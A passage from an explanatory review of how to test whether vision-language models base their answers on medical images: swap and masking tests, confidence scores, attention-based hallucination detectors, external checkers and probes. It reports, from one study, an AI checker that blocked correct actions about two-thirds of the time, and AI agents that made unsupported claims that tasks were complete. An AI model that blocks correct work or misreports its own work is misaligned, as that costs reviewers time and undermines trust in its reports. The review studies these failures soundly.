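(Gemma's difference is slightly off because it uses only the questions answered under both swaps.)

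When the replacement film reversed the correct answer, the four systems that use the image still repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. Some of the other answers may have changed for reasons besides the finding, because the two films also differ in the patient, the view and any medical devices. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only the questions where both films had the same view, the difference fell to between 16 and 34 for the four systems and stayed near zero for Mistral. They found the same grouping of systems on CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital.

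The swap works on any system that returns text, and it needs no marked regions. But choosing the replacement requires knowing the original film's label, so a hospital can use the swap to judge whether to trust a model on a type of finding, but not whether to trust its answer about a new patient.

### Confidence on grounded answers

The June abstract claims that confidence flags ungrounded answers in models that use the image. The claim is based on comparing right answers that changed when the marked region was hidden ("grounded") with all other right answers ("ungrounded"). Gemma's average confidence was 97.5% on grounded answers and 45.6% on ungrounded ones, and GPT-5's was 100% and 48.6%. If this comparison were sound, a confidence threshold would catch many of the ungrounded answers that a masking test finds.

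Both the groups and the confidence figures are faulty. Gemma's ungrounded group has 1,580 answers, but only about 250 come from films where anything was masked. The rest are in the group because no one tested them. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", the probability of its choice can't be below 50%, so the 45.6% average can't be its confidence in its answers. The formula in the paper gives the probability of "yes", which is close to zero for a confident "no". Every answer in the grounded group was a "yes", because all the marked films had the finding. The comparison therefore mostly separates "yes" answers from "no" answers.

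The revision compares only right answers on films with a marked region, and uses the probability of the answer given. The result is reversed.

| System | Confidence when the answer changed | Confidence when it stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 68.7% | 91.2% |

The answers that depended on the marked region had lower confidence in all four systems, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. The differences may also have little to do with grounding, since a smaller change can flip an answer whose confidence is close to 50%. Either way, a high score doesn't indicate that the model used the region.

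Average confidence on wrong answers was between 81% and 98%, and calibration error was 25% to 51% for the language models. The probability of "yes" does contain some information about the film. Among questions about the same finding, it separated films with the finding from films without it with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 in the systems that use the image. The AUROC was exactly 0.50 in the text-only model, which gets an identical prompt for both. Even in the systems that use the image, the signal is too weak to support a threshold and gives little indication of which individual answers are grounded.

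### Why an unmoved answer may still be right

Suppose a hospital accepts an answer only if it changes when the evidence is hidden, and refers the rest. In the June audit, GPT-5 gave 359 correct answers on films with a marked region, and hiding that region changed 24.5% of them, or about 88. The rule would refer the other 271 correct answers. Some of the 88 may not have depended on the marked region either, since covering an irrelevant corner with a rectangle changed 9.7% of the answers.

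Human readers do no better on this test. In the revised audit, two radiologists read 100 cases with the finding present, once with the original film and once with the marked region hidden. With the region hidden, one changed 38% of the answers that had been right, and the other changed 13%. A rule that refers answers for review when they stay the same would have referred most of both radiologists' right answers.

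A model can give the same answer after the marked region is hidden and still be relying on the image. Some findings are visible across the whole film or in a second place outside the box. The boxes are also imperfect. One radiologist judged that 58 of 120 boxes covered the main location of the finding, and another judged that 47 did. Hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of RAD-DINO's correct answers, even though RAD-DINO reads no text and so has little besides the image to go on.

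The test is useful for referral only if wrong answers stay the same more often than right ones. The revised audit doesn't report this directly, but we can calculate it for two models from the audit's counts, using all 452 questions with a marked region.

| Model | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57 of 325 (18%) | 20 of 127 (16%) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 125 of 373 (34%) | At most 2 of 79 (3%) |

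The mask test barely helps with Qwen3-VL-32B. The rule would accept 77 answers, 20 of them wrong, for an error rate of 26% against 28% with no rule. With MedGemma, it would accept about 126 answers with at most two errors. However, every film in this set has the finding, so every "yes" is right and every "no" is wrong, and accepting all of MedGemma's "yes" answers would have kept 373 answers with no errors. The mask test appears to work for MedGemma because the model rarely switches from "no" to "yes" when part of the film is blacked out. On a mix of healthy and sick patients, its correct "no" answers would rarely change either.

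Replacing the whole image may not separate missed findings from correct normal readings. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each film with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5-4B then said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, though Gemma often declined, in many cases explaining that the picture had no chest in it. When these models answer, every "yes" to the real film becomes "no" and every "no" stays the same, so comparing the two answers adds nothing to the original answer. A rule that sends unchanged answers to a person would refer every missed pneumothorax, but also every correct normal reading. At a hospital where 98% of films are clear, a model that reads them well would have nearly all of its work sent to a person.

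## Checking each claim against the place in the image it refers to

Grounding verification checks the single claims in an answer instead of the answer as a whole. Suppose a VLM writes about a chest film: "Small pleural effusion on the left. Enlarged heart. No pneumothorax." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) The check has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims, here three.
2. Find the part of the image that each claim refers to, such as the base of the left lung for the effusion.
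3. Judge whether that part of the image supports the claim.
4. Send the unsupported claims to a person.

The reviewer gets a sentence and the region of the image to check it against, instead of having to search the whole image. For steps 2 and 3, a system can use the VLM's attention as it generates each word, or run a separate tool such as an object detector. Claims like "No pneumothorax" are hard to check with either method, because an absent finding has no location in the image.

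Most of this research uses everyday photographs, where it is easy to tell whether an object is there. The photographs usually come from COCO, a public collection in which people marked 80 kinds of object. A tool called CHAIR compares the object words in a caption with those marks and counts any word without a match as a hallucinated object.

### Which mentions are claims

A caption can name an object without claiming it is present, as in "a rack for bicycles" or "no cars in sight". Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call such mentions non-assertive and measure how often detectors wrongly flag them as hallucinations. They collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five open-weight VLMs. GPT-4o classified each mention, from the text alone, by whether it asserted that the object was present. Two people relabelled 250 of the mentions and agreed with GPT-4o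 about 91% of the time. The researchers then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the correct claims.

At that setting, the detectors flagged between 14% and 80% of the non-assertive mentions. SVAR, which adds up a word's attention to the image and treats a low total as a sign of hallucination, flagged 97% to 100% of the negated mentions, depending on the VLM. This is probably because a word like "cars" in "no cars in sight" draws little attention to the image. Plain token entropy flagged only 4% to 7% of the negated mentions. Since radiology reports consist largely of negated findings, an attention score like SVAR could flag most of a report whether or not the findings are correct.

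Training a detector on non-assertive examples makes it flag fewer non-assertive mentions, but this works better for some VLMs than for others. For LLaVA-1.5, about 100 examples cut the share of non-assertive mentions that were flagged to between 4% and 6%. The four newer VLMs needed five to ten times as many examples for a similar result, and their detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations. Filtering out non-assertive mentions before scoring also removed real hallucinations, probably because these models phrase the two similarly.

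### How many flags are right

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 object claims, 50 are false. A detector that misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones would flag 95 of the 950 true claims and 45 of the 50 false ones, so 45 of its 140 flags, or about a third, would be right.

The check is still useful. A person who reads the 140 flagged claims leaves 860 unread, 5 of them false, so the error rate in the accepted claims falls from 5% to 0.6%. The check is less useful if one flag sends a whole report to review. A report with ten claims, all true, has only a 35% chance of getting no flags, so the reviewer would see about two-thirds of such reports.

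The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the VLM hallucinates. Hsu and colleagues measured hallucination rates in captions of random photographs, and the table applies the same 10% error rates to their figures.

| Source of the claims | False claims per 1,000 | True claims flagged | False claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
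| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 57 | 94 | 51 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89 | 91 | 80 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 282 | 72 | 254 | 78% |

Researchers test many detectors on LLaVA-1.5, which makes false claims so often that the detectors' flags look reliable. Newer models make fewer false claims, so more of the same detector's flags fall on correct ones, and reviewers waste more time checking them.

Detectors also wrongly flag non-assertive mentions. For every 1,000 object mentions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produces about 50 non-assertive ones, 63 hallucinations and 887 correct claims. When Lookback Lens, a trained detector that uses attention, is set to flag 10% of correct claims, it also flags 67% of this model's non-assertive mentions. That makes about 89 false flags on correct claims and 34 on non-assertive mentions, so even if it catches every hallucination, only about a third of its flags are right.

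### Scores that read the model's attention

When a VLM writes "dog", its attention should rest on the dog. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, turn this idea into a number. A separate model divides the image into kinds of thing, such as dog, sofa and floor. The method adds up the word's attention within each kind, computes the entropy of those shares and divides by the highest possible entropy. The result, SAE, runs from 0 (all attention on one kind of thing) to 1 (attention spread evenly). The reliability of the word is then

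$$R = M\,(1 - SAE)$$

where $M$ is the share of attention that goes to the image at all. The method averages $R$ over the middle layers of the model.

Here are three invented words in an image with three kinds of thing, each with $M = 0.30$.

| Word | Attention shares | SAE | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog", real | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| "Cat", hallucinated, attention spread out | 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
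| "Bowl", hallucinated, attention on a round lampshade | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The score flags the cat but not the bowl, because it measures how concentrated the attention is, not whether the attention falls on something that matches the word. On descriptions of 1,000 COCO photographs, it slightly outperformed the best competing method, with an AUROC of 0.766 against 0.749 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 against 0.747 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

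VIG-TUQ, by Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, uses the image to decide which tokens matter. Its score is a weighted sum of the entropy $H_t$ of each token:

$$U = \sum_t w_t H_t$$

The weight $w_t$ combines the token's share of the answer's total attention to the image and its share of the total change in the model's predictions when the image is removed. Tokens that depend on the image therefore count for more.

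This helps with long answers in which much of the uncertainty comes from filler words, but it does little for prior-driven errors. A word that the model writes from its prior has low entropy and, if it hardly depends on the image, a low weight as well. If "fork" has an entropy of 0.05 and a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.01 to the total. If the answer is a single token, such as "no", both shares equal 1, so the score is entropy times a constant and ranks answers exactly as entropy does. On images that contradict the prior, entropy ranked the answers of two VLMs worse than chance.

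Averaged over seven open-weight models, VIG-TUQ had a higher AUROC than plain entropy on all four question sets, for instance 0.684 against 0.642 on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD. It takes 1.37 seconds per question including the answer, against 4.69 for semantic entropy. But its four AUROC values lie between 0.631 and 0.684, so when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, it still rates the wrong answer as less uncertain roughly a third of the time.

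*LookBack* penalizes low use of the image directly. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LookBack*, score each token by

$$u_t = \ln p_t + \alpha \ln A_t$$

where $p_t$ is its probability and $A_t$ is the share of the model's attention on the visual tokens at that step. The score of an answer is an average of $u_t$ that gives more weight to tokens with a high $A_t$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an invented "fork" with a probability of 0.93 and 5% of attention on the image scores −1.57. "Spoon", with a probability of 0.60 and 20% of attention on the image, scores −1.32 and wins.

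A diagnostic test shows why the extra term might help. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each question, picked the one with the highest confidence score, and then scored the same answers again without the image. The same answer ranked first both times in 36% to 64% of cases, compared with 4% by chance, so the confidence score mostly reflected how plausible the text was. With LookBack, by contrast, replacing each image with a random one removed 90% to 112.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's gain over picking an answer at random.

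The table gives the average performance over four benchmarks when each method picks one of 5 or 25 sampled answers.

| Model | Random pick | Best rival | LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.2 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 71.6 | 72.3 |

Picking the best of several answers to one question is easier than referral, which requires comparing answers to different questions. If all 25 sampled answers are "no pneumothorax" for a film that shows one, LookBack can only pick the best-supported wrong answer. Cho and colleagues describe attention to the image as only a proxy for correctness. Most of the remaining errors they examined involved relations and comparisons, where the answer named the right things but misjudged how they compare.

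### Attention scores partly measure where a word stands

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a baseline that ignores the image and the meaning of the text, and treats an object as more suspicious the later it first appears in the caption. Averaged over six open-weight VLMs and 5,000 COCO photographs, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.797, or 0.805 when the object's position was divided by the caption's length. The best of the seven detectors, SVAR, had 0.813.

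The researchers then tested whether the detectors use an object's position in the text. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, deleted all the earlier sentences, and scored the objects again. The scores fell, although the image and the objects were the same. To separate the effect of position from that of losing the earlier content, they also replaced the earlier sentences with text unrelated to the image, which kept each object in about the same place. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 93% of the fall in SVAR and 98% of the fall in a score based on attention to the earlier words. It explained 67% for GLSim, which compares a word's internal vector with those of the image and the prompt, and 20% for Contextual Lens.

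One likely reason is that attention weights add up to one. As the caption grows, more of that total goes to earlier words, so a late word gives the image a smaller share whether or not the object it names is in the image. LookBack's $A_t$ and the $M$ in the reliability score are the same kind of share, so they may have the same weakness.

On newer models, some detectors outperform position alone. For Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR reached 0.793 and position 0.739, and for Gemma-4-E4B, GLSim reached 0.802 and position 0.722. Chen and colleagues also found that detectors with access to the model's internals owe their advantage over token probabilities to hallucinations that come from language rather than from the image. That advantage may help catch prior-driven errors, but the detectors that rely on position can be nearly independent of the image, and they fell to near chance in a setting where hallucinations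 came earlier in the text. *HaloProbe* (2026) addresses this by modelling position and repetition separately from the other signals. It beat the previous best detector by over 3 points of AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

If attention scores owe much of their accuracy to a word's position, they should do worse on yes-or-no questions, where the answer always comes first. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this prediction. Its detector, CADMP, measures how much a word's attention to the image shifts from one layer to the next and how much the word's probability changes when the most attended regions are turned gray, then feeds both measurements into a small trained network. The paper compares CADMP with older scores on captions and on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether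 an object is present. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | Score | Captions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SVAR | 0.809 | 0.702 |
| | Entropy | 0.726 | 0.811 |
| | CADMP | 0.874 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SVAR | 0.742 | 0.701 |
| | Entropy | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| | CADMP | 0.826 | 0.825 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | SVAR | 0.825 | 0.625 |
| | Entropy | 0.624 | 0.832 |
| | CADMP | 0.871 | 0.811 |

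On captions, CADMP beat the best of the older scores by 4.6 to 8.4 points, depending on the model. On yes-or-no questions, it was slightly better than entropy for two models and worse for the third, while SVAR was far worse than entropy for all three. The two tests differ in more than position, so these results don't prove that position explains the difference. Still, a hospital that asks "Is there fluid around the lung?" should not expect the gains reported for captions.

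### What the attended region contains

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, question whether the amount of attention is very informative. They compared real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is strongest, the amount was about the same for both kinds of object, and in the examples they show, attention was focused on particular regions for both. This need not contradict Song and colleagues, who measured how spread out attention was rather than its amount, and found the largest difference in the middle layers.

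The researchers then hid the attended regions and ran the model again. About two-thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. These came from confusing regions, such as a blurry dark rectangle that the model had described as a phone. The other third remained, and the model attended to other regions instead. These were prior-driven errors, such as a microwave reported in a kitchen without one.

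To find out what the attended region contains, their detector takes the three visual tokens that a word attends to most and passes the tokens' internal vectors through the model's word-prediction matrix. This technique, called the logit lens, turns each vector into the word it most resembles. If none of the three resulting words is close in meaning to the caption word, the detector flags the caption word. For a real suitcase, the attended region decoded to word pieces such as "suit". For prior-driven errors, the region often decoded to an object that was really there, although the model had written something else.

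This method follows the four steps more closely than any attention score, since it finds a region and checks whether it supports the claim. Its precision (share of flags that were right) was 0.79 and its recall (share of hallucinated objects flagged) was 0.80, compared with 0.65 and 0.72 for SVAR. The recall figure covers both kinds of hallucination, so recall on prior-driven ones alone may differ.

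The detector's precision would probably drop on a newer model. In a separate test with similar photographs, about 20% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B named were hallucinated. If the detection test had the same mix, the detector wrongly flagged between 5% and 6% of real objects. If a newer model had a hallucination rate of 6% and the detector performed the same, about half of its flags would be right. It is also unclear whether the method would work in medicine, where the evidence for a finding may be a faint line that doesn't decode to any particular word.

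### Checkers outside the model

An external checker does not depend on the VLM's attention, and it works with closed models. For photographs, the obvious choice is an object detector. Song and colleagues use one in a test with a walking robot. LLaVA-1.5-7B names the objects that the robot should go to, and YOLO-World, a detector that accepts any label, draws a box around each one. In single-target runs, the model proposed 0.92 targets per run that matched nothing in the scene. After the researchers adjusted the model's attention, that number fell to 0.25, and the share of successful runs rose from 67% to 92%. Detectors also make errors, and when one misses a real object, the result is the same as for a hallucinated one.

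Checking radiology reports requires a model that can recognize medical findings. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a checker to detect wrong findings and wrong locations. For training data, they altered findings and their locations in real reports to create pairs of true and false claims for each image. On reports from several report-writing models, the checker's results had a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.997 with verification against the radiologists' reference, where 1 is perfect agreement.

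The coefficient is nearly perfect, but it compares two sets of scores and doesn't measure the share of false sentences that the checker catches. The training errors were also synthetic, so the checker may do less well on errors that a model makes from its priors. It targets findings and locations, so size errors, such as a nodule reported as 5 mm instead of 15 mm, are outside its scope.

In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) describe a text-based verifier that compares an AI statement about a patient's film with the radiologist's report and the evidence the statement cites. They built its training examples automatically from public reports and articles on Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and two radiologists labelled a sample of the test reports. The verifier suits an assistant that explains a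 film to a doctor after a radiologist has read it, but it can't check a VLM that is the first to read the film, because no report exists yet.

The best comparison of rules and a language model as checkers involves no images. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, fill in simulated radiology records in German. The 48 invented cases asked for tasks such as recording who had been told about an urgent finding. Of these, 43 also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side. Each agent did every version three times, once with only basic permission checks, once with 11 fixed rules added, and once with the rules and a language model, Gemma-4-31B, that reviewed every entry before the system saved it.

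| Safeguard | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | None | – |
| Rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Rules and language model | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

The rules checked, for example, whether a cited source existed and was current. Their effect on errors alone was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6.1-point fall to a 0.5-point rise. The two together cut errors by 6.2 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 9.5. Two-thirds of the blocks stopped a correct action. This did not detectably lower the agents' success, because an agent could revise a blocked entry and try again, but a person who had to settle each block would have lost time.

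The remaining errors were plausible, as prior-driven errors are. In the cases with a misleading document, the agents opened that document 83% of the time, whether or not they went on to make an error, and 58% of the wrong statements cited it. A rule that confirms a source exists cannot confirm that the source is right. Replacing Gemma with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not reduce errors for two of the agents. These tests used only text, so they show how checkers behave as safeguards but not how well any of them judges a film.

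### Missed findings make no claim

A checker that starts from the claims in the text can test a hallucinated object because the text mentions it, but it cannot detect a finding that the model missed and the text never mentions.

In Corbière and colleagues' test of chest X-ray reports, missed findings made up 70% of the best model's serious errors on MIMIC-CXR, so a perfect check that removed every unsupported finding would still leave most of those errors. A fixed report that called every X-ray normal had almost no unsupported findings, so a score that counted only those would rank it above the model.

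The same problem arises when researchers tune a model to hallucinate less. Song and colleagues also used their score to steer attention while LLaVA-1.5-7B generated text, and they varied the steering strength.

| Strength | Sentences with a hallucinated object | Real objects that the description mentions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 68.2% |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 37.8% |
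| 0.7 | 1.4% | 8.9% |

At the highest strength, the model rarely hallucinates because it mentions very little. The researchers warn about this and chose a strength of 0.5. Omissions that are harmless in a description of a holiday photograph can do harm in a radiology report, for example when the model leaves out a nodule.

Many missed findings do appear in the report as denials, such as "no pneumothorax" on a film that shows one. A denial has no region to check. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025), which links each phrase in a report to none, one or several places in the image, treats "No pneumothorax" as a phrase that should have no place. This is sensible when the denial is correct, but a wrong denial uses the same words, so finding no region for the phrase doesn't show whether it is true. To test a denial, the checker has to search everywhere the finding could be.

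A check for omissions therefore has to start from a list of findings that could be present. One option is for the system to ask about a fixed list of findings for every image, so that even those the report doesn't mention get an explicit answer and a confidence score. But if the same VLM answers the questions, its prior also affects these answers. When asked directly about a tumor or gross abnormality, the eight models in the brain MRI study still missed between 31% and 96% of the slices that showed a lesion. A long list also produces more false alarms. With 18 findings and a 10% false-alarm rate on each, 85% of normal scans would get at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

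The other option is to run an independent detector on every image and compare its findings with the report. The detector needs a very low false-alarm rate because it searches every image, not only for the findings the VLM claimed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax, and the VLM reports 12 of them, misses 8 and makes no false reports. A detector that misses 10% of pneumothoraces and flags 10% of clear films then runs on the 988 films the VLM called clear. It catches 7 of the 8 misses but also flags 98 clear films, so only 7% of its flags are right, compared with 32% for the object claims. For a third of its flags to be right, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. It also has to make different mistakes from the VLM, or it will miss the same findings.

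There is little direct evidence that omission checks work. In the simulated radiology records, the language model looked for relevant omissions when an agent reported a task as complete. However, Eminovic and colleagues rated ordinary omissions as medium severity, so the fall from 19.4% to 13.2% doesn't include them. They counted an omission with immediate consequences as an unsupported claim that the task was complete. The researchers could score omissions only because three radiologists had agreed in advance on a list of mandatory statements for each case, and a hospital has no such list for a new scan.

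The chest CT system by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues comes closest to an independent detector for images. Its detection network picked up most of the rare findings that other report writers left out, but only 41% of the findings the system reported were correct. A hospital using the network as a checker would drop the findings already in the report and send the rest to a person. The remaining findings would probably be correct less than 41% of the time, because a finding that appears in both the network's output and the report is more likely to be real.

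## Reading or training a better confidence signal inside the model

A VLM's stated confidence may leave out information that its internal state contains. To recover that information, some researchers leave the VLM unchanged and train a small network to read its internal state, while others retrain the VLM so that its stated confidence better matches its accuracy. Both approaches separate right from wrong answers much better on data like the training data, but few tests cover prior-driven errors.

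### Stated confidence against token probability

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* compares two confidence scores for the same answers. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM identified the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. They also saw each photograph with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three strengths. The "internal" score is the average token probability, which comes from the model's output, not its internal vectors.

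Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The table shows how well each score ranked its answers.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

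Token probability is clearly better than stated confidence in the three middle rows. The clean row is weak evidence because it depends on a single error, which scored below 92% of the right answers. In the strongest low light, the only condition with many errors, token probability ranked answers no better than stated confidence. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below random choice, while the average token probability fell by only 0.057. SmolVLM failed there too, with 42% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54 for token probability.

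The paper recommends using token probability for referral and checking image quality before the model sees the image. This makes sense for damaged photographs, but the test used random dishes as the wrong options, so it did not create a strong expectation that conflicted with the image. On the ViLP images that contradict an expectation, a score based on token probabilities did worse than chance.

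### How a probe turns an internal vector into a score

The probe that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained with black images is a variant of a simpler method that uses only real images. Researchers save the model's hidden state $h$, an internal vector, at a chosen layer and token for a few thousand questions with known answers. They label right answers $z = 1$ and wrong answers $z = 0$, train a small network to predict $z$ from $h$, and fit a temperature on separate images so that the scores match the model's accuracy.

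The simplest probe is logistic regression on the vector:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{loss} = -\left[z \ln p + (1-z)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A wrong answer scored 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one scored 0.2 adds 0.22, so training lowers the scores of vectors that tend to come with errors.

A probe could in principle catch a prior-driven error. For example, a model may answer "no" on a film with an unmistakable pneumothorax because it underuses the image. The vector the probe reads may still contain signs of the pleural line, even though they barely affect the answer, and the probe could learn that "no" is often wrong when those signs are present. However, it needs enough such errors in its training set. If 98% of the "no" answers there are right, giving every "no" a high score already brings the loss close to its minimum.

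### Image quality and other shortcuts for the probe

A probe uses anything in the vector that correlates with errors, including the type of question and the quality of the image. If most errors in the training set come from blurred images, the probe can get a good AUROC by detecting blur. It would then give a high confidence score to an answer that misses a pneumothorax on a sharp film.

This risk affects one part of an attempt to find out why an answer is wrong. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four open-weight VLMs on about 7,000 questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They had removed every question that any of the models answered correctly with a blank white image. For each remaining question, they checked in turn:

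- whether the model recognizes the subject, meaning that it says "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones
- whether it answers the question correctly
- if not, whether it answers correctly once the question includes the subject's name

A model that answers correctly only when given the name has stored the fact but can't retrieve it from the picture, while one that fails both versions lacks the fact. In one example, a VLM shown the Mukden Palace in Shenyang placed it in Beijing and, when asked, identified it as the Forbidden City. This looks like a prior-driven error in which a more famous palace replaced the real one, but the scheme groups it with a failure to identify a rare plant.

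Vo and colleagues then trained a probe for each check, using vectors from before the answer begins. Vectors at the image tokens best predicted whether the model would recognize the subject, and vectors at the end of the prompt best predicted whether it would answer correctly. Telling a missing fact from an unreachable one was difficult. In a proof-of-concept test, they applied a matching remedy to each case, such as repairing the image or supplying the subject's name, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points.

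The datasets had no poor images, so Vo and colleagues created the "failing to see" cases. They blurred, compressed and shrank each picture and added noise until the model no longer recognized the subject. One probe then had to separate these cases from pictures of subjects that the model had never recognized. Only the first group is damaged, so a probe could do this well by detecting damage alone. The researchers describe this part as a controlled stress test, not a model of natural failures. Detecting damage also wouldn't show whether the model used an undamaged image.

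### The same answer on two different images

A better test for a probe is to swap one real image for another. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this for their method, DualRead, in *Separating Capability from Confidence*. They first trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B on 4,919 SLAKE questions with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. This improved accuracy but made stated confidence uninformative. In the run they inspected, MedGemma's stated confidence was 100% for all 1,061 test answers, and Qwen's was 100% for all but one.

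They then froze each model and trained two probes with the loss above. One reads the vector just before the answer starts and estimates whether the model can answer this question about this image. The other reads the vector at the end of the answer, along with a summary of the image tokens that most resemble the answer. DualRead averages the two probes' log-odds, so scores of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.79.

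For the swap test, Xie and colleagues paired each image with another for which the same question has a different right answer. The strict version keeps only pairs where the model gives both images the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. For example, the model might answer "no pneumothorax" for both a clear film and a film that shows a pneumothorax. The result is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the lower confidence, with ties counting half. A confidence score that depends only on the question and the answer gets 0.5.

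Each cell gives Qwen's result, then MedGemma's. The plain probe reads one vector from a middle layer, and BICR is the probe trained with black images.

| Score | AUROC, SLAKE | AUROC, six other datasets | Strict swap test, SLAKE | Strict swap test, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Plain probe | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.77 | 0.48, 0.64 |
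| BICR | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.71, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.64 |
| DualRead | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.56, 0.68 |

On SLAKE, all three probes gave the wrong answer the lower score in 69% to 80% of the pairs, so they respond to the image as well as the question. The differences between the probes are about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is unclear whether DualRead's extra parts help here.

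Of the tests applied to these trained methods, the strict test comes closest to measuring prior-driven errors. It doesn't isolate them, because a model can also repeat an answer when the second image is hard to read. The results outside SLAKE are too uncertain to support a conclusion, because they average three datasets and the published figures for Qwen on VQA-RAD are consistent with only about four pairs per run.

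DualRead also did worse on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones. On SLAKE, its AUROC for the two models was 0.84 and 0.85 on closed questions, compared with 0.97 for both on open questions.

### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* changes the VLM itself. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to describe the image, reason about it, answer, and then state two scores from 0 to 10: $c_v$ for what it saw and $c_r$ for its reasoning. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

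$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

This mean stays close to the lower score. A visual score of 0.3 and a reasoning score of 1.0 give 0.46, whereas the ordinary average is 0.65. With $z$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - 2(\Phi - z)^2 - 0.4(c_v - \tilde{S})^2$$

The second term rewards calibration, and the last pulls the visual score towards $\tilde{S}$, an estimate of how well the model saw the image. Xiao and colleagues need an estimate because nobody has labelled whether each description is right. They start from

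$$S = \ln \frac{D}{H}$$

where $D$ measures how much the model's predictions change when 80% of the image is hidden (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and $H$ is their entropy with the full image. They calculate $S$ over the description and rescale it to between 0 and 1.

For the invented pneumothorax films, I assume that hiding the evidence returns the model to its prior of 98% "no".

| Film | Answer | Answer with the evidence hidden | $D$ | $H$ | $S$ |
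|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line, full weight (right) | Yes, 91% | No, 98% | 3.26 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| Clear line, underused (wrong) | No, 93% | No, 98% | 0.034 | 0.24 | −2.0 |
| No line (right) | No, 99% | No, 98% | 0.0031 | 0.056 | −2.9 |

Unlike VAUQ, $S$ ranks the correct detection above the missed pneumothorax, because $D$ also reflects which answer the model favors. But $S$ is lowest for the correct normal reading, so it can't distinguish a default "no" from one that the film supports.

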